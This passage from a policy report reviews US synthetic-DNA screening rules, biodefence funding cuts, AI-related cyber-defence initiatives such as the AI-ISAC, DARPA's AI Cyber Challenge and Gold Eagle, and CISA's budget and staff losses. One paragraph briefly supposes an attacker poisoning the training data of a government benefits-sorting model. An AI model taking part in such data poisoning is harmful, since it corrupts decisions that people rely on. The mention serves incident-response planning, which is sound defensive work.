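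| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the supplier | The supplier, in a signed statement | The government, through a public list of "Adherent Suppliers" |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Length of sequence to check | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised |
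| Reports of suspicious orders | From the supplier | From the supplier and the screener |
| In force for grant-holders | April 2025 | In stages, fully in October 2027 |

The most important change is in who vouches for suppliers. NIST will write the standards, decide which sequences are of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by simulating attacks. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years, so investigators could trace an order long after it shipped.

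HHS and the Department of Agriculture will jointly keep the public list of suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide from a company that trains researchers in compliance. Manufacturers, resellers and outside screening firms can meet the conditions jointly. A small DNA company could therefore pay a verified screening firm to check its orders instead of building software that could pass NIST's tests.

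The 50-nucleotide threshold was already in Biden's framework, so it is not a tightening. It would have applied from 13 October 2026, and under the new schedule it applies in full about a year later. In return, the government should be able to tell whether suppliers meet it, which it could not do before. That is probably worth a year's wait, but it does not explain why officials needed 18 months to write the policy.

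### Machines, reports and penalties

Benchtop synthesisers are hard to regulate because no supplier checks each order. The new policy requires the machine itself to get approval from a verified screener before it prints a sequence. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

This applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older ones are already in laboratories, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Gronvall was one of three specialists *Science* asked about the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper summary of the *Science* article.

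The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Verified screeners will now also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and NIST will set common procedures and deadlines. NTI counts this among the policy's strengths.

The Action Plan called for a way for suppliers to share data with each other, which is different from reporting to the FBI. On its own, a supplier cannot know what another has already found out about a customer. The Wilson Center found no sign of a data-sharing system in August, and the published accounts of the November policy do not describe one. Federal authorities could choose to use the FBI reports to warn suppliers.

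The penalties apply to buyers. Under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, compliance now counts towards the government's decision to pay, and the government can recover up to three times its losses. Institutions can also lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the institution, as Weathers had recommended.

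Suppose a postdoctoral researcher at a university with 200 federally funded biology laboratories buys a gene from a cheap supplier that is not on the list. In principle the government could treat the purchase as the university's violation, and every laboratory there would have reason to worry about its grants. The university therefore has a strong motive to block such purchases in its ordering system, which is a much better control than relying on each scientist to remember the rule.

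Officials are also unlikely to bar a major research university for five years over one careless order, and universities know this. The penalty will more plausibly lead administrators to tighten purchasing to avoid any dispute. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* that the policy would add a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

### From the Action Plan to full force

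王 reports that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the process ends about 11 October 2027. That is almost 27 months after the Action Plan and nearly three and a half years after Biden's framework.

Within those 340 days, NIST must finish its standards and verify screeners against them, and suppliers must connect to a verified screener. HHS must then publish a list with enough suppliers for thousands of laboratories to buy from without shortages or much higher prices. If NIST runs late, the government will have to choose between postponing the rule and telling scientists to buy from only a few suppliers.

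Before the policy came out, NIST already had a programme called *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and its staff had worked with outside developers of screening tools to compare the tools on a common set of test sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, describes the comparison. Comparing tools with their developers is a good way to create a standard, but certifying the tools is a different job, because a company that fails will lose customers and may dispute the result.

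### Who pays for the checking?

NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". The phrase is common in executive documents, but it matters in practice here because verification by NIST is the main difference between the new policy and the old one.

This work does not appear to have a separate appropriation. *Science* reported that the government had given NIST the task without enough money. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but told the journal that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain.

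The budget calendar supports Endy's doubt. Most of the 340 days fall in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, five weeks before the policy came out. The president had sent Congress a budget for that year months earlier, so any request for this work would have had to anticipate the policy. The year also began under a stopgap bill. Unless Congress adds money in a full-year act, NIST will have to pay for standards, testing and mock attacks from its existing funds.

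NIST also has fewer staff after the dismissals that Democrats raised at the January 2026 hearing. Their figures were not specific to biosecurity, so they do not show that the screening team shrank. But a smaller agency will find it harder to move people from other work to screening.

HHS is probably responsible for the list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's more detailed guide states. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, assigns the list to NIST, which would make NIST's workload larger than NTI's account suggests.

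Other costs fall outside the federal budget. Suppliers will pay for screening and record-keeping, and are likely to pass some of the cost on to laboratories, many of which will pay it from federal grants. Having others fund most of the system can work well, as it does with safety rules in many industries, but only the government can do the independent test.

### Buyers with private money

Like the Action Plan's proposal, the new policy does not cover buyers without federal research money. It says officials should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so.

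Suppliers that sell to both universities and private firms may screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. Esvelt hopes they will. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than suppliers that screen. According to NTI, the policy's preamble states that responsible companies have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards.

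This explains why major American DNA-synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, which would make their competitors bear the same costs. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the issue's political momentum partly to industry support and agreement between the parties on national security. The policy brief also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. A large supplier that already screens would gain if the rules were expensive for newcomers.

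Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in June 2026 (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026).

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to private buyers. The Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, comes from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to customers in the United States, with audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of such laws. Another bipartisan proposal, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, deals with NIST's role.

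NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one law that also covers resellers and makers of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against both natural and AI-designed sequences. The White House policy needs review only every four years, and a later president could drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's.

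NTI hopes to see a law passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. If Congress passed a law in March 2027, Commerce's rules would be due by March 2028, five months after the executive policy takes full effect. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles, and even a popular bill can wait a long time, as the CREATE AI Act has.

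A federal law still could not control what a foreign supplier sells to a foreign customer, a limit Gronvall also noted in the executive policy. Hopkins is more hopeful, arguing that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but much less so for companies that sell only in their own countries.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, while legitimate customers continue to get DNA cheaply and without much trouble. Sentinel Bio first set these targets in June 2026 and repeated them the day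 after the White House issued its policy, so it still sees work to do beyond that policy.

### Vaccines, hospitals and the rest of biodefence

Gronvall supports screening but told *Science* that it is only one tool among many, since synthetic DNA is not the only possible source of a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and human-caused pandemics. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report led by Biden's former homeland security adviser, also treats screening as one part of prevention, and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering.

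Vaccines and hospital preparedness fully count as defensive investment, and the Trump administration cancelled or tried to cut much of what it inherited in these areas.

In May 2025 HHS cancelled Moderna's contract to develop a vaccine against bird flu and other influenza viruses with pandemic potential. The awards totalled $766 million, but the saving was smaller because Moderna had already done some of the work. The department argued that mRNA vaccines, which give the body genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, had not been tested enough.

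In August 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The projects were funded by BARDA, the federal agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Kennedy said the data showed these vaccines failed to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader vaccine technologies. His department had already announced a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses.

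As Kennedy argued, mRNA vaccines' protection against catching COVID faded as the virus changed, but they continued to protect well against severe illness and death. They are especially valuable for biodefence because developers can design one within days of learning a new virus's genetic sequence, whereas they must grow the virus first to make an inactivated vaccine. Against a new threat, that speed could matter more than how long the protection lasts. The whole-virus programme replaces some of the money but not the ability to design vaccines this quickly.

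In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the administration also proposed ending the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals get ready for emergencies, arguing that the program was wasteful and that states should pay. The administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by about $18 billion, roughly 40%, and the White House accused the agency of wasteful spending and risky research. Congress rejected the NIH cut and kept the agency's budget at about its previous level.

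In 2025, the Trump administration left the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created in 2022, with almost no staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the country's system for governing biosecurity as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. The weaknesses it criticizes are much older than the administration, but an office with so few staff would have made them harder to fix.

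The stated reasons for these decisions concerned vaccine technology, waste and the role of the states, and none depended on how freely AI models circulate. If the government had treated defence as a condition of open release, it would have had an obvious reason to keep the bird flu contract or replace it with something equally fast, since a vaccine can still protect people when screening misses a dangerous order.

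## What became of the Action Plan's cyber-defence promises?

Most of the AI Action Plan's cyber promises were to provide information, which agencies could largely have done with their existing staff. By early December 2026 they had published some guidance, but the AI-ISAC, the plan's one new institution for cyber defence, did not appear to have opened. The government did more under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, after AI companies had built models that could find large numbers of software flaws.

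### The AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects reports of attacks from organisations in one industry and warns the others. Suppose someone breaks into a water company through a flaw in its remote-access software. The company tells the water industry's ISAC, whose analysts work out how the attacker got in and tell other members how to block the same attack, without naming the victim. Members that act quickly can fix the flaw before the attacker tries to use it against them.

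Members' fees pay for most ISACs. The main exception was the Multi-State ISAC, which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs for state and local governments. CISA paid much of its cost until September 2025, when it ended the funding and the centre began charging members. The Action Plan did not say who would pay for an AI-ISAC. Large AI companies could easily afford fees, but a small utility that needs the warnings might not be able to.

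Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security was to set up the AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure owners.

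On 3 February 2026, six months after the plan, Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo". Officials were considering several options and had no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had.

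That was a reasonable worry, since a bank that suffers an AI-assisted attack can already call a financial ISAC. The technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, had responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. But if duplication was the problem, the government could have paid existing centres to do the extra work. One of them, the Multi-State ISAC, has started without that money. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with the Multi-State ISAC and OpenAI to test how AI can help state and local governments defend their networks.

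The Wilson Center's audit of the plan does not mention the AI-ISAC, and there is no public sign that it has a budget or any members. In November 2026 a White House AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. An AI-ISAC would have been an obvious place to report them.

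Companies also hesitate to share information because it might expose them to lawsuits or regulators. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, gives them some protection, but Congress has extended it only for short periods. One extension ran to 30 January 2026, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), and the next to 30 September. The law was close to expiring again in mid-November. A company's lawyers have little reason to approve a long-term sharing agreement when the legal protection may end within weeks.

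Homeland Security itself weakened another form of protection. In 2025 it closed the council where officials and infrastructure companies had met privately since 2006. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the old council's liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said executives had relied on those protections to speak candidly about weaknesses.

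### Guidance, known weaknesses and playbooks

Agencies did publish guidance for companies. In December 2025 CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies issued principles for using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advised operators to check whether AI suits the task and to keep people responsible for safety decisions. NIST has also drafted a document on security gaps in AI data centres, according to the Wilson Center.

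These documents partly keep the plan's promise of guidance, though they mostly help organisations that use or host AI.

It is harder to judge whether agencies told companies about weaknesses they had found in AI systems. Under the plan, they were to use existing channels. One was already described in a playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025, under Biden. It explained how companies could voluntarily share information about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what the agency would do with it. Agencies may have passed on many warnings in private, which is often the right way to handle an unfixed flaw. But they have not published a count, so outsiders cannot tell whether they shared more after the plan.

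The plan wanted CISA to revise the 2021 playbooks, not the one from January 2025. The 2021 playbooks give civilian agencies step-by-step instructions for dealing with a break-in or a newly discovered flaw. The revision would require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI officials.

Suppose an attacker tampers with the training data of a model that sorts benefit claims. The usual response, restoring the system from a backup, would fail if the backup contained the same corrupted model. The security chief would need someone who knew how the agency had trained the model and when the data changed.

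CISA does not appear to have published a revised edition. The revision needed writers and consultation but no new appropriation, so the lack of a budget line cannot explain the delay. The loss of experienced staff might explain it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand people had left CISA, including experts in AI security.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The clearest American case of defensive spending that also produced open tools is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA announced in August 2023, two years before the plan. It was a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It concentrated on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which banks, hospitals and power companies use. ARPA-H, the government's agency for ambitious health research, joined as a partner because hospitals are often slow to repair their software.

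The prizes came to $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to help them compete. The seven teams that reached the final received $2 million each in August 2024, and the top three finalists shared $8.5 million a year later.

For the final, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and gave the teams' systems 54 million lines of code to search. A system earned points by finding a flaw, producing an input that triggered it, and writing a patch that removed it without breaking the program. Wrong answers lowered a team's score, which mattered because maintainers have to read every report.

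DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025, 16 days after the White House published the Action Plan. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million.

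The 18 real flaws are better evidence than the 54 planted ones, because organisers choose planted flaws that a system has a fair chance of finding. But 18 is a small number for so much code. The low cost is more impressive, since a human specialist could easily spend days on one such flaw.

All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million to teams that got their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

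A contest entry still needs a lot of work before a volunteer maintainer can use it, partly because the teams built their systems for the contest's own cloud computers. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on a laptop, and Team Atlanta later published a framework for running such systems outside the contest. There is little public evidence yet that the people who maintain the software in hospitals or power stations routinely use these systems.

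The contest counts as defensive investment, but it had less to do with open-weight models. The finalists mainly used closed models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access to theirs. The government paid for open-source tools that anyone can inspect and adapt, but a maintainer may still have to pay a large company for the models the tools rely on.

### How the response to Mythos departed from the plan

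In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

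The order shifted the focus from weaknesses in AI systems to using AI to find weaknesses in other systems. It told Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure owners could coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm their findings and prioritise repairs. CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

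It also gave Treasury and CISA 30-day deadlines, whereas the plan had set no deadlines for its defensive actions. CISA was to speed up the defence of federal networks by using directives that civilian agencies must obey. Companies took part voluntarily.

The order also moved responsibilities. The plan had given Homeland Security the lead on sharing threat information, but the order gave the clearinghouse to Treasury, which Horizon says was not a major leader on AI policy before Mythos. The plan had made CAISI the main tester of advanced models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to need special handling, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do this testing.

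Developers of such models can offer the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This applies the idea behind Toner's adaptation buffer, since defenders could use a model to look for flaws before attackers have it. A developer of an open-weight model could also take part, but once it published the weights it could no longer control who used the model. The order does not mention open models, or say that defences must improve because of them.

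Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's approach to security weaknesses had "veered" from the plan and created uncertainty in the market. The change partly made sense because a group for sharing news about flaws in AI systems would have done little about a model that finds flaws in old banking software. But it left the AI-ISAC and the playbooks unfinished while agencies started something new.

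### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July 2026. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that officials worried attackers could use the new models against the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks. The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

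A month later CISA described a smaller plan. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle would sort incoming reports, check them and remove duplicates. Reports that met the usual standards would then go to VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate repairs. VINCE belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, from the law firm Wiley.

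Sorting reports is still useful. If three AI companies scan the same open-source program in one week, its maintainer might receive three descriptions of the same flaw, along with dozens of false alarms. Gold Eagle could reduce these to one confirmed report. The maintainer would still have to write or approve the patch, and every organisation that runs the program would have to install it.

*The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Faegre Drinker, notes that commentators questioned whether Treasury had the authority to coordinate other sectors and whether the Carnegie Mellon team could handle so many reports. Another concern was that a single store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises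 were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to repair first.

By October the White House had a separate AI task force, and CISA was not visibly part of it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Experts later told Geller, for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA has spent years building relationships with these companies that a new group cannot quickly replace. In late November the White House was reorganising its cyber offices again after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). FinCEN is a bureau of the Treasury, the department in charge of the clearinghouse.

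### Civilian defence and military money

Executive Order 14409 provided no new money and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The White House said it had built Gold Eagle with the government's "existing authorities and resources". The order told the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could support people developing AI tools to detect flaws.

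Congress had provided much larger sums for military cyber work in the tax and spending act that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, shortly before the Action Plan. The table compares them with the civilian efforts.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million in prizes | Finding and repairing flaws in open-source software |
| 2025 act: DARPA cybersecurity | $20 million | Research |
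| 2025 act: AI at Cyber Command | $250 million | Military cyber operations, which include both defence and attack |
| 2025 act: offensive cyber operations | $1 billion | Attacking adversaries' systems |
| Executive Order 14409, including Gold Eagle | No new money | Protecting federal networks and civilian infrastructure |

Only the first and last rows are clearly defensive investment for civilians. DARPA's $20 million might produce tools that companies can use, as the contest did. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, may protect the country by disrupting foreign hackers, but its money does not go towards repairing hospitals' computers. The offensive money is more than thirty times the contest's prize money.

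Other military spending is harder to separate, because the Pentagon's request of about $15 billion for cyber activities in fiscal 2026 combines protecting its own networks with operations against others. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The agreements may make the armed forces more effective, but they do not directly benefit a civilian utility.

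For a utility, fixing a security flaw often costs more than finding it. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios, in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), that repairing the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than updating ordinary software. An operator may have to shut equipment down, test the repair and bring in a contractor. A grant for better detection tools would not pay for this work, and might add to the list of repairs the operator could not afford.

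## How large were the cuts to CISA, and did they contradict the plan?

The Action Plan relied on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for much of its civilian cyber defence. CISA had 3,395 employees in September 2024 and 2,285 in March 2026, a loss of 33%. Congress cut the agency's budget by only 9% between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, after President Trump requested a 17% cut. Most of those who left CISA were dismissed or resigned before Congress decided on the budget.

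A smaller CISA could still have written the guidance and playbooks that the plan asked for, but it was less able to help small hospitals and utilities act on them.

### What CISA does for hospitals, utilities and states

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their networks, but hospitals, power companies and state governments can choose whether to accept its help, most of which is free.

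Suppose criminals break into a county hospital's network on a Monday and plan to lock its files for ransom on Thursday. A security company that watches the criminals' servers spots the hospital's address and tells CISA. Someone at CISA finds out who runs the hospital's computers and phones them, which may give the hospital time to shut the intruders out. Months earlier, CISA might also have scanned the hospital's internet-facing computers for known flaws, and one of its regional advisers might have gone through the results with the staff.

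State governments use the same services and also get help with election systems. The agency's National Risk Management Center studies threats that could affect whole industries, such as a power failure that stops water pumps. CISA also supports emergency communications, school safety and bomb-disposal training, so not all of its budget goes on cyber security.

Much of this depends on employees who know whom to call and have those people's trust, so staff numbers are a better guide than the budget to what outsiders receive.

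### Requests, appropriations and staff

Most of the figures in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

| Fiscal year | President's request | Enacted by Congress | Funded posts | Full-time equivalents | Staff on the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $3.0 billion (Biden) | $2.873 billion | 3,732 | 3,294 | 3,178 (September 2025) |
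| 2026 | $2.378 billion (Trump) | $2.605 billion | 2,649 requested | 2,324 requested | 2,285 (March 2026) |
| 2027 | $2.487 billion (Trump) | No full-year act by mid-November 2026 | 2,865 requested | 2,528 requested | Not yet known |

Funded posts include vacancies. A full-time equivalent is 2,080 hours of work in a year, so two half-time employees count as one. The government's change of staff database in 2025 can hardly explain a fall of more than a thousand, though some observers worry that the old and new figures don't match exactly.

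Trump's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut CISA's budget by $495 million, or 17.2%, from its 2025 level of $2.873 billion to $2.378 billion.

Congress restored just under half of that money. A House panel first approved $2.7 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut to 4.6%*. Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, proposed an amendment to bring the figure closer to Trump's, according to The Hill's *House Republicans advance 2026 Homeland Security funding bill*. In January 2026 negotiators settled on $2.6 billion. A dispute over immigration enforcement delayed the department's funding, and the act became law on 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year.

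The official explanation of the act, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists $2,218.6 million for CISA's operations, including salaries, and $386.5 million for equipment and construction, which add up to the $2.605 billion in the table. Congress provided about $260 million more than Trump requested for operations and about $34 million less for equipment and construction.

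Congress also tried to protect the workforce directly. The explanation told CISA to keep enough staff for its legal duties, at least ten regional offices, and at least one cyber adviser for each state or territory. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) contrasted this with the administration's approach. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-86* (2026) gives the explanation the same standing as a joint statement by House and Senate negotiators. Agencies usually follow such statements because the same committees write their next budget, but the staffing instructions are weaker than a requirement in the act itself.

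### Why the published figures differ

News reports said the 2026 request would cut about 1,000 jobs, but they counted jobs differently. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) counted funded posts, which would have fallen by 1,083, from 3,732 to 2,649. Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025) counted full-time equivalents, which would have fallen by 968, from 3,292 to 2,324. Both are cuts of 29%. The Congressional Research Service's starting figure is 3,294 full-time equivalents, two more than Defense One's.

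The budget cut was also reported as $420 million, which Defense One later corrected to $495 million. The smaller number covers only the operations account, which would have fallen from $2.38 billion to $1.96 billion. Trump's request for the whole agency also happened to be $2.38 billion, so that figure can refer to either CISA's operations budget before the cut or its entire budget after it.

MeriTalk put the proposed cut at 16%, which would fit as a share of Biden's unfulfilled request of about $3 billion but not of the enacted 2025 budget. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) put the cut that Congress agreed to at about $300 million; the exact figure is $268 million.

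### How staff left before Congress decided

Congress decides how much an agency may spend, but the administration hires and dismisses most of the staff. In early 2025 it dismissed some CISA employees and offered others deferred resignation, which let them stop work but stay on the payroll until the fiscal year ended on 30 September. People familiar with the plans told Nextgov/FCW that the administration wanted to shed around 1,300 employees. Hundreds had already left by the end of May, when the detailed budget request came out. The 2025 budget still funded 3,732 posts.

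CISA's official headcount fell by only 217 in the year to September 2025, then by 893 in the next six months. Deferred resignation probably explains the difference. Many of those 893 had probably stopped working in spring 2025 but would still have been on the payroll that September.

The funding dispute may have driven others out. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress his department had lost about 8% of its workforce over the shutdowns. The longest ran from 14 February to 30 April 2026.

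The 2026 request therefore cannot have caused most of the early departures. Congress's decision to restore some of the money did not bring these people back, since many had other jobs by then.

### What the $707 million figure means

The White House published its budget request for fiscal 2027 on 3 April 2026, 27 days before Congress finished the 2026 act. It proposed cutting $707 million from CISA, but the agency's total would have fallen by only $386 million. AFCEA, an association for military and intelligence communications specialists, attributed the difference to internal adjustments and transfers.

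The main transfer came from Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, which Trump wanted to close. CISA would have taken over much of its work, including a centre that watches for disease outbreaks and $44 million in research and development. The $707 million counts cuts to CISA's existing work without subtracting the money that would have come with the new duties.

Neither figure is measured against the 2026 act, because Congress had not yet passed it. The 2027 request is $118 million, or 4.5%, below the act. But Congress also used the act to move the weapons office's programmes to other parts of the department, so CISA's 2026 budget does not include them. Excluding the transferred work, CISA's request could be as much as $440 million below what Congress had just provided. This is an upper limit because some of the adjustments, such as higher pay, benefit existing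 programmes.

House Democrats described the proposed loss of 867 posts as nearly 900 jobs on top of those already lost. But the White House measured the cut from the old total of 3,732 funded posts, many of them already empty. The request would have left 2,865 posts, 580 more than the number of people CISA employed in March 2026. It would mainly have made existing losses permanent, although some programmes would still have had to dismiss people.

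Congress was still working on the 2027 budget in the autumn of 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved a homeland security funding bill on 11 June by 34 votes to 27, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act* (2026). Republicans said the bill gave CISA $2.4 billion, CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reported. *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026), from the committee's Democrats, put the cut at more than $250 million, which is consistent with the Republicans' rounded total. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five bills for the year on 16 November.

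### Which services shrank

In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed cutting 35 posts and $70 million from the National Risk Management Center, and $45 million from cyber training. It also proposed ending the election security programme, which had 14 posts and $39.6 million. Congress provided the $39.6 million anyway, but CISA had said in March 2025 that it would end its election security support, so states may not have received the help that Congress paid for.

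CISA's field advisers visit hospital and utility staff. Defense One reported that by mid-2025 at least half of the agency's regional offices and nearly all of its operational divisions had no permanent head. Congress responded with $4 million to hire security advisers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that weeks before that money became law, the White House had asked to shrink the adviser force in 2027 and end CISA's work on the safety of chemical plants.

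CISA lost David Stern, the driving force behind its ransomware warnings, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The agency may have kept sending warnings after he left, but the scheme depends on tips from private researchers, who may be slower to share them with someone they don't know.

The proposed cut that would most reduce CISA's contact with outsiders was to its stakeholder engagement division, which runs partnerships with industry and foreign governments. The 2027 request would remove 120 of the division's 145 posts and more than $50 million, according to MeriTalk. CISA said it would concentrate on its duties as the lead agency for certain industries and as national coordinator. Coordination still requires contact with outside organizations, so most of that work would have to move to other divisions or stop.

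States lost CISA's funding for the Multi-State ISAC, and industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator that the agency had also become less responsive, according to the letter that Greig described. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked CISA whether staff cuts had weakened its regional support (DiMolfetta 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*).

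### The Energy Department's cyber office

The Energy Department has its own office for protecting the electricity grid from hackers, sabotage and natural disasters. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget from $222 million to $179 million (19%) and its staff from 96 to 66 (31%).

The proposed cut of thirty jobs is small beside CISA's losses, but the office is the obvious place for a power company to turn if CISA can't help. Shrinking both at once makes it harder to argue that one would make up for the other. The office may not have lost those people, since the final budget was up to Congress.

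### The case for the cuts

The administration argued that CISA should return to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. It accused the agency of political misuse and said some of its offices duplicated other state and federal programmes.

The accusation of misuse goes back to the 2020 election, when CISA publicly rejected claims of fraud, and to its later work on disinformation. It gained some legal support in October 2023, when a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment by helping to press social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court overturned the resulting order in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether CISA had acted unlawfully.

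Even if the accusation is right, it can justify only a small part of the cuts. The election security programme made up 8% of the money and about 1% of the posts that Trump wanted to remove in 2026.

The budget partly supports the argument about CISA's core mission. The 2026 request increased funding for infrastructure security, as the argument implies, but it cut cybersecurity operations, which help defend the federal networks that the administration said CISA should concentrate on.

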